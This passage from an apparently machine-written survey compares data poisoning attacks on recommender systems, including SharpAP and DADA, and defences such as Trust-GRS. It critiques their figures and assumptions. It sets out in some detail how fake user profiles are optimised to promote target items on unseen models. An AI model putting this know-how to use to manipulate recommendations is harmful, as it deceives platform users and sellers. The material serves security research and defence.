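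The evidence on plausibility is weaker. For R-Trojan, it consists of plots in which fake profiles lie scattered among real ones, but the positions come from the attack's own detector, which the fake profiles were optimised to fool. RAGAN's reviews had lower perplexity than R-Trojan's, meaning that a language model assigned a higher probability to their wording. Perplexity measures fluency, and a fluent review can still look machine-written. Yang and colleagues did not try existing fake-user detectors, which they considered inadequate because most examine only ratings.

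Gu and colleagues ran two such detectors, and both were worst at detecting Agent4SR's accounts. Removing the reviews slightly increased the attack's effect on the victim's prediction error, from 0.058 to 0.068 on the first model, which they interpreted as a loss of stealth. They left the detection of machine-written text out of their study.

### Real profiles behind the black-box label

The table compares what the attackers need. None of them knows the victim's parameters, although R-Trojan and RAGAN were also tested against their own surrogate, DeepCoNN++.

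| Attack | Data from the victim | Outside data or models | Queries | Victims tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPU | 90% of records in the main test, plus false ones | none | none | WRMF, NCF, LightGCN |
| Mao and colleagues | half of the users | none | none | WRMF, ItemAE, Mult-VAE |
| PC-Attack | at most 10%, the target's real users, and total numbers of users and items | public data from another platform | none | seven models that don't read reviews |
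| R-Trojan | all ratings and reviews | GPT-2 | none | WRMF, NCF, LightGCN, DeepCoNN, DeepCoNN++ |
| RAGAN | all ratings and reviews, or half | Gemini, product pictures and descriptions | none | the same five |
| Agent4SR | no interaction data | GPT-4o-mini, product information | fake accounts browse the items shown | two models that use ratings, two that also read reviews |

Most of these attacks treat the model as a black box but still use the victim's data. R-Trojan and RAGAN build fake accounts from the profiles of the victim's users, and PC-Attack copies items from real buyers' histories. The R-Trojan paper defends assuming full access to the data much as Tang and colleagues did, by arguing that anyone can read a site's reviews, though reviews leave out views and unreviewed purchases. In 2025, the same group's RAGAN paper called R-Trojan's assumption unrealistic, but its main results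 still use all the data.

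## Poison optimised for models other than the surrogate, from 2022

An attacker who holds a site's data can train a surrogate on it, but still has to guess which model the site runs. Most gradient-based attackers use WRMF as the surrogate and hope the poison also works on the site's model, as Tang and colleagues did in 2020 with the attack later papers call RevAdv. From 2022, researchers changed what the attacker optimises, first by choosing which users to concentrate on and then by computing the poison against altered versions of the surrogate.

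### Concentrating on users who are easy to reach

In *Revisiting Injective Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2022), Li, Di and Chen argued that existing attacks waste most of a small budget. They called users "easy" if the target item already ranked in the top third of the catalogue for them, and "difficult" if it ranked in the bottom third. On MovieLens-100K, difficult users had the largest influence on RevAdv's gradient, yet few of them ended up with the target in their top 50. The fake users also clustered in one community of similar people and barely affected the other two. Similar users pull the gradient in the same direction, so a large community can outweigh the rest.

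Their attack, DADA, still solves the bi-level problem but replaces the attacker's objective. For each user whose list does not yet contain the target, the attacker maximises

−log(1 − b₁s) + λ × σ(b₂(s − s₀ − c))

Here s is the surrogate's score for the target, s₀ is the score before the attack, and c is the smallest rise in score among users. The attacker sets b₁, b₂ and λ. The slope of the first term is b₁ ÷ (1 − b₁s), so with b₁ = 1 a user with a score of 0.8 counts four times as much as one with a score of 0.2. The second term is steepest for users whose scores have risen least, which moves the attack towards communities it has not yet affected. Once the target enters a user's list, that user stops counting.

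The table shows the lift in HR@10, in percentage points, with 1% fake users and five randomly drawn targets.

| Victim | MovieLens-100K, RevAdv | MovieLens-100K, DADA | MovieLens-1M, RevAdv | MovieLens-1M, DADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 1.16 | 3.19 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| NCF | 1.35 | 4.19 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| LightGCN | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 1.05 |

DADA did better in every test, but its lead varied with the victim model and dataset. On MovieLens-1M, it reached about 36 more users than RevAdv on WRMF but only about five more on NCF. On MovieLens-100K, its lead was largest on NCF. DADA uses the surrogate's scores to estimate which users are easy to reach. A user who is easy to reach on WRMF may be much harder to reach on another model, and DADA's objective doesn't account for this.

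### Does poison overfit its surrogate?

Xie and colleagues think the main problem is that the poison overfits, exploiting features of the surrogate that other models lack. Their first evidence is the test described at the start, where RevAdv's poison was less effective on other models than on WRMF. The table below draws on their later tables for a wider check. It gives RevAdv's lift in HR@20, in percentage points, with WRMF as the surrogate and 1% fake users. SGL and SimGCL are graph-based models that add contrastive learning.

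| Dataset | WRMF | BPR | LightGCN | SGL | SimGCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 1.29 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Gowalla | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Amazon-book | 0.021 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.052 |

MovieLens is the only dataset where the poison worked best on the model it was made for. On Gowalla, it lifted the targets about four times as much on LightGCN as on WRMF, and on Amazon-book it affected SimGCL the most.

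These figures don't rule out overfitting, because some models may be easier to poison. Xie and colleagues' results allow a comparison between transferred poison and poison designed on the victim itself, for one victim and one dataset (LightGCN on MovieLens). RevAdv's lift was 1.15 points when the attacker used LightGCN as the surrogate and 0.74 points with WRMF, so the transferred poison kept only about 64% of the effect.

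### Optimising against a nearby, less favourable model

Xie and colleagues' remedy, SharpAP (sharpness-aware poisoning), starts from a worst-case argument. Consider every model that fits the poisoned data well, and pick the one on which the attack works least. If the attacker improves the result on that model, every other model in the set must do at least as well for the attacker. Nobody can search all possible recommenders, so SharpAP searches only among slightly altered copies of the surrogate. This adds a third level to the bi-level problem:

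- outer problem: choose the fake data D_M to minimise the result of the middle problem
- middle problem: choose a change δ, no longer than ε, to maximise L_adv(Θ* + δ)
- inner problem: Θ* = arg min L(D and D_M)

Xie and colleagues call this a min-max-min problem. The length of δ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, taken over all the surrogate's parameters. For a small ε, the most damaging change points along the gradient g of the attacker's loss with respect to the parameters:

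δ = ε × g ÷ ‖g‖

For example, suppose a surrogate has one real user, whose number is 0.6, and one target item, whose number is 0.8. The predicted score is the product of the two, 0.48. If the attacker's loss is minus the score, its gradient is (−0.8, −0.6), which has length 1. With ε = 0.05, the user's number falls to 0.56 and the item's to 0.77, so the score drops to 0.43. The attacker then works out which fake clicks would raise the score on this altered model.

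One round of the attack goes like this:

1. Train the surrogate on the real and fake data.
2. Compute δ and add it to the trained parameters.
3. Compute the gradient for the fake profiles at the altered parameters.
4. Update the profiles, and keep only the highest-scoring items in each one, up to the permitted number.
5. Go back to the unaltered surrogate and train it on the new data.

To a first approximation, the attacker minimises L_adv(Θ*) + ε‖g‖. Suppose one set of fake profiles has a loss of 1.0 and a gradient of length 10, and another has a loss of 1.2 and a gradient of length 2. RevAdv would select the first set because its loss is lower. With ε = 0.05, SharpAP scores the first set 1.5 and the second 1.3, so it selects the second, which is less effective on the surrogate but loses less of its effectiveness when the parameters shift.

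The extra step is cheap. Adding it to RevAdv on MovieLens lengthened the computation from 465 to 483 seconds.

### The results in people

Xie and colleagues added SharpAP to five attacks: RevAdv, RAPU, DADA, CLeaR (the attack from *Unveiling Vulnerabilities*) and DDSP. DDSP, from *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation* (2025), was designed for a kind of sequential model that was not among the victims here. SharpAP raised HR@20 in all 75 comparisons across the five attacks, five victims and three datasets.

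The table shows HR@20 on MovieLens-1M, where 60 fake accounts each chose up to 38 films. The last two columns give the differences as numbers of real users, out of 6,014.

| Victim | No attack | RevAdv | RevAdv with SharpAP | Users added by RevAdv | Further users added by SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 6.14% | 7.43% | 7.83% | 78 | 24 |
| BPR | 2.94% | 3.33% | 4.34% | 23 | 61 |
| LightGCN | 4.17% | 4.91% | 6.42% | 45 | 91 |
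| SGL | 1.71% | 1.96% | 2.29% | 15 | 20 |
| SimGCL | 1.52% | 2.03% | 2.34% | 31 | 19 |

SharpAP helped most on BPR and LightGCN, where it more than tripled the number of people RevAdv reached. The gain on these two models is several times the variation between runs that Xie and colleagues report, but on WRMF the gain is no larger than that variation.

SharpAP is reported to boost HR@20 by 48% on BPR and 27% on WRMF when added to RevAdv. Those percentages compare the combined attack with no attack, so they include RevAdv's own contribution. Compared with RevAdv alone, the increases are about 30% on BPR and 5% on WRMF.

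The target films may have been easier to promote than typical ones. A list has 20 places for 3,232 films, so five films drawn at random would appear on at most 3.1% of lists on average. The clean WRMF model showed the targets to 6.1% of users, which suggests that the films drawn happened to be more popular than average.

In a separate test, Xie and colleagues picked all five targets from the less popular 80% of the catalogue. RevAdv raised HR@20 on BPR from 0.29% to 0.41%, and adding SharpAP raised it to 0.48%. With 60 fake accounts, the combined attack reached about 11 more people, compared with about 177 more when the targets were popular.

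On larger catalogues, the effect almost disappears. Amazon-book has 52,643 users and 91,599 books, and a 1% budget allows about 526 fake accounts with up to 57 books each. RevAdv raised HR@20 on WRMF from 0.1615% to 0.1820%, or about 11 people, and SharpAP added about six. The attack's best result on this dataset was DDSP with SharpAP on SimGCL, which reached about 48 more people, fewer than one for every ten fake accounts.

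Another experiment aimed to promote films to women but not to men, and measured success by the difference between the two groups' hit ratios. Xie and colleagues report that SharpAP improved RevAdv by 600% for unpopular films on WRMF. The difference rose from 0.14 to 1.05 percentage points. If the men's lists stayed the same, that increase would correspond to hits for about 16 more of the 1,705 women.

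### A more complex surrogate transferred worse

Many recent recommenders are graph-based, so an attacker might expect a graph-based surrogate to work better. Xie and colleagues repeated the MovieLens test with LightGCN in place of WRMF. The table shows by how many percentage points RevAdv raised HR@20.

| Surrogate | WRMF | BPR | LightGCN | SGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 1.29 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
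| LightGCN | 0.89 | 0.17 | 1.15 | 0.11 |

LightGCN was a better surrogate than WRMF only when the target was also LightGCN. It was less than half as effective as WRMF for attacking SGL, even though SGL builds on LightGCN. Xie and colleagues suggest that the poison exploits details of the distant links LightGCN uses, which matter less in other models, but they did not test this directly.

With SharpAP, poison made on WRMF raised LightGCN's hit ratio to 6.42%, while poison made on LightGCN itself raised it only to 6.08%. The same happened with all five attacks. Overfitting to the surrogate cannot fully explain these results, because the poison worked better on LightGCN when it was made on a different model. The reason may be that a smoother surrogate can help the optimiser find better poison, which is how Demontis and colleagues explained a similar result with classifiers.

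For RevAdv with SharpAP, the tables for the two surrogates give identical scores on WRMF (7.83%) and BPR (4.34%), and the NDCG scores also match. Two different surrogates are unlikely to produce the same four averages, so one table may contain copied values. The other four attacks have different scores in the two tables and still improve with SharpAP, so the general finding does not depend on the suspect entries.

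The clean score for SimGCL also changes, from 1.52% in one table to 2.42% in the other. This score is measured without an attack, so the choice of surrogate should not affect it, and the clean scores of the other four models are the same in both tables. Comparisons between the two tables are therefore unreliable for SimGCL.

### What the mathematical bound assumes

Xie and colleagues support SharpAP with a proof. If the victim's parameters Θᵥ lie within a distance ε of the surrogate's, and the attacker's loss is smooth, then

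L_adv(Θᵥ) ≤ L_adv(Θ*) + ε‖g‖ + Cε²/2

where C limits how quickly the gradient can change. RevAdv reduces only the first term on the right, and SharpAP reduces the first two together. The algebra is standard. The difficulty is the assumption that the two models lie close together.

Xie and colleagues defend it by pointing out that most recommenders represent users and items as lists of numbers and learn them from the same data. But measuring the distance between two models requires matching up their parameters. WRMF and BPR can have parameters of the same shape, but NCF has neural network layers with no counterpart in WRMF. LightGCN starts from similar lists but blends them before computing a score, so the same starting numbers would give different recommendations. The bound also uses a single function L_adv for both models, but here each model has its own.

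Even two copies of WRMF can have very different user and item vectors. Suppose a user's vector is (1, 0) and an item's is (0.8, 0.6), which gives a score of 0.8. Rotating both by 90 degrees turns them into (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), and the score is still 0.8. An attacker would see the same recommendations, but the user's vector has moved by about 1.41, or 28 times the ε of 0.05 that Xie and colleagues use.

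Because rotation leaves the recommendations unchanged, the argument would still hold for two similar matrix factorisation models if some rotated version of the victim lay within ε of the surrogate. That seems unlikely with ε set to 0.05, since the limit applies to all the parameters together. Spread evenly over the roughly 9,300 lists of numbers for MovieLens's users and films, it allows each list to differ by only about 0.0005. Xie and colleagues do not report the distance between any two trained models.

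*Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (2023) had earlier applied the same technique to other kinds of machine learning, but made a more modest case for it. It uses the technique mainly because retraining a model can produce different parameters each time. The paper acknowledges that searching near one trained model does not explicitly account for a change of architecture, but reports that the technique still improved the attack when the architecture changed.

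The case that SharpAP's poison transfers to other models is likewise empirical. Xie and colleagues plot the attacker's loss around the trained surrogate and find it smoother with SharpAP, but the plot shows the effect of changing WRMF's parameters, not of replacing WRMF with another model. A useful control would move the surrogate's parameters the same distance in a random direction. If that improved transfer as much as SharpAP does, the gain would come from adding variety rather than from finding the worst case.

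The attacker also has to choose ε without seeing the victim. In Xie and colleagues' tests, SharpAP behaved like the original attack when ε was too small, and the poison weakened when ε was too large. They used 0.05 throughout, but they show the effect of varying ε with LightGCN as the victim, and an outsider would not have those results.

### Using several surrogates

A more direct way to prepare for an unknown model is to compute the poison on several models. When an attack uses only one surrogate, the choice of surrogate can greatly affect its success. *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* presents Leg-UP, an attack that trains a neural network to turn samples of real profiles into fake ones, guided by a surrogate. With 50 fake accounts on Amazon's tools and home-improvement data, Leg-UP's HR@10 on one autoencoder was 0.41% when the surrogate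 was another autoencoder and 100% when the surrogate was SVD++, a form of matrix factorisation.

The paper concludes that changing the surrogate usually makes little difference. Most of its tests support this, and the same change never moved RevAdv's hit ratio by more than 1.4 points. But an attacker who cannot see the victim cannot know beforehand whether their attack will be one of the exceptions. Choosing the surrogate most similar to the victim would not have helped in this case either, since SVD++ was the better surrogate even when the victim was the same type of autoencoder that the attacker could have used instead.

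Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation*, had already built a group of surrogates for LOKI, the reinforcement learning attack that practises on a simulator. Each model in the simulator ranks the items, and the simulator combines the rankings by weighted voting:

score of item i = −(1/M) × Σ wₘ × rankₘ(i)

M is the number of models and wₘ is the weight of model m. With two equally weighted models, an item that ranks 3rd on one and 11th on the other does as well as an item that ranks 7th on both. The agent's reward is a weighted average of the estimated effects on the models, which discourages fake profiles that work on only one model.

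LOKI beat simple rules on Amazon beauty data, but the tests give little evidence on whether using a group of surrogates helped. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the group with a single surrogate. They hid one type of model from the attacker to serve as the victim, yet describe the simulator as combining "all the methods", so it may have included the victim's type. The effects were also small in absolute terms. With 3% fake users, the targets reached about one of the 20 chosen users (about 5.5%) on FPMC, a model that combines matrix factorisation with the order of purchases.

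Evidence from outside recommendation is more encouraging for an attacker. *MetaPoison* (2020), which poisons image classifiers, found that poison made on one surrogate was ineffective and that success rose with the number of surrogates, levelling off at around 24. Restarting the surrogates from new random parameters during the attack raised the success rate from 51% to 60%. But the 24 surrogates were at different stages of training, so they did more to make the poison robust to variation in training than to an unfamiliar architecture.

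*TransferBench*, a benchmark for attacks that alter a trained model's inputs, warns that earlier tests of surrogate groups were too optimistic, partly because they gave too little attention to how the choice of surrogates affects the result. Tests on recommenders could easily be too optimistic for the same reason. A group containing WRMF, BPR and LightGCN would probably do well against SGL, but a sequential model or one that uses reviews would be a much harder test. Xie and colleagues did not compare SharpAP with a group of surrogates, which is the most obvious alternative.

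### Defending against transferred poison

Xie and colleagues tested three defences meant to remove fake accounts before training or make the model less sensitive to them. PCA (principal component analysis) finds groups of suspiciously similar users and removes them. APT (adversarial poisoning training) adds the operator's own fake users, designed to make the model more robust. During training, PamaCF slightly changes the numbers that represent each user, by an amount that depends on how large those numbers are.

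The table shows HR@10 on MovieLens-1M.

| Attack and victim | No defence | PCA | APT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RevAdv on BPR | 1.25% | 1.21% | 1.13% | 1.19% |
| With SharpAP on BPR | 1.81% | 1.62% | 1.54% | 1.46% |
| RevAdv on LightGCN | 1.86% | 1.84% | 1.70% | 1.67% |
| With SharpAP on LightGCN | 2.59% | 2.41% | 2.53% | 2.16% |

Every defence lowered the targets' exposure, but SharpAP still gave them more exposure under each defence than RevAdv did with no defence. The table omits the clean scores, which work out to about 1.1% for BPR and 1.5% for LightGCN from Xie and colleagues' earlier percentages. Measured from those scores, PamaCF removed nearly half of the exposure SharpAP added on BPR and about 40% on LightGCN. These figures are estimates, because a defence can also change how often a model recommends the targets without an attack.

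Xie and colleagues plot the learned user embeddings and find that RevAdv's fake users form tight clusters, while SharpAP's are scattered among real users. They take this as a sign that SharpAP is harder to detect. The PCA results do not fit that reading well, since PCA reduced exposure more for SharpAP than for RevAdv on both victim models.

Fake users may also be detectable during training. In *Trust-GRS* (2025), Mu, Liu and colleagues trained LightGCN on data poisoned by nine attacks. In every case, the model's error fell faster on fake users than on real ones in the early rounds. They suspect this happens because fake users resemble one another, so the model learns their pattern quickly.

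Deleting the users with the lowest error did not work well enough. After five rounds of training, the lowest 1% of the data was 98% fake, but the lowest 5% was only 81% fake. Some fake users survived the deletion and kept promoting the target, while the loss of real users made recommendations worse. Trust-GRS therefore uses the suspicious users only as a starting point:

1. Take a small set of users whose error falls fastest.
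2. Find the items that many of them share, using PageRank (a method that scores items by their links), and treat these as probable targets.
3. Rate every user by how many probable targets they chose.
4. Train the graph-based model again, giving suspicious users and items less influence on their neighbours.

The second step can expose fake users that the first one missed, because the fake users promote the same items. In tests against 12 attacks on three datasets, Trust-GRS reduced the targets' HR@50 to zero every time, while PCA hardly changed it.

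The attacks were weak to begin with, however. On MovieLens-1M, with fake accounts equal to 5% of real users, most attacks gave the targets an HR@50 of about 0.2%, or 12 users. A film ranked at random would reach the top 50 for about 1.3% of users. Mu and colleagues also do not report the targets' scores before the attack, so it is unclear whether zero is their normal exposure or the defence suppressed them. An operator would need to know, because suppression could harm a seller who had nothing to do with the fake accounts.

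The 12 attacks include CLeaR but not RevAdv or SharpAP. SharpAP's poison may be harder to detect with Trust-GRS, because Mu and colleagues saw the error fall more slowly when fake users made up a smaller share of the data, and Xie and colleagues used a budget of 1%.
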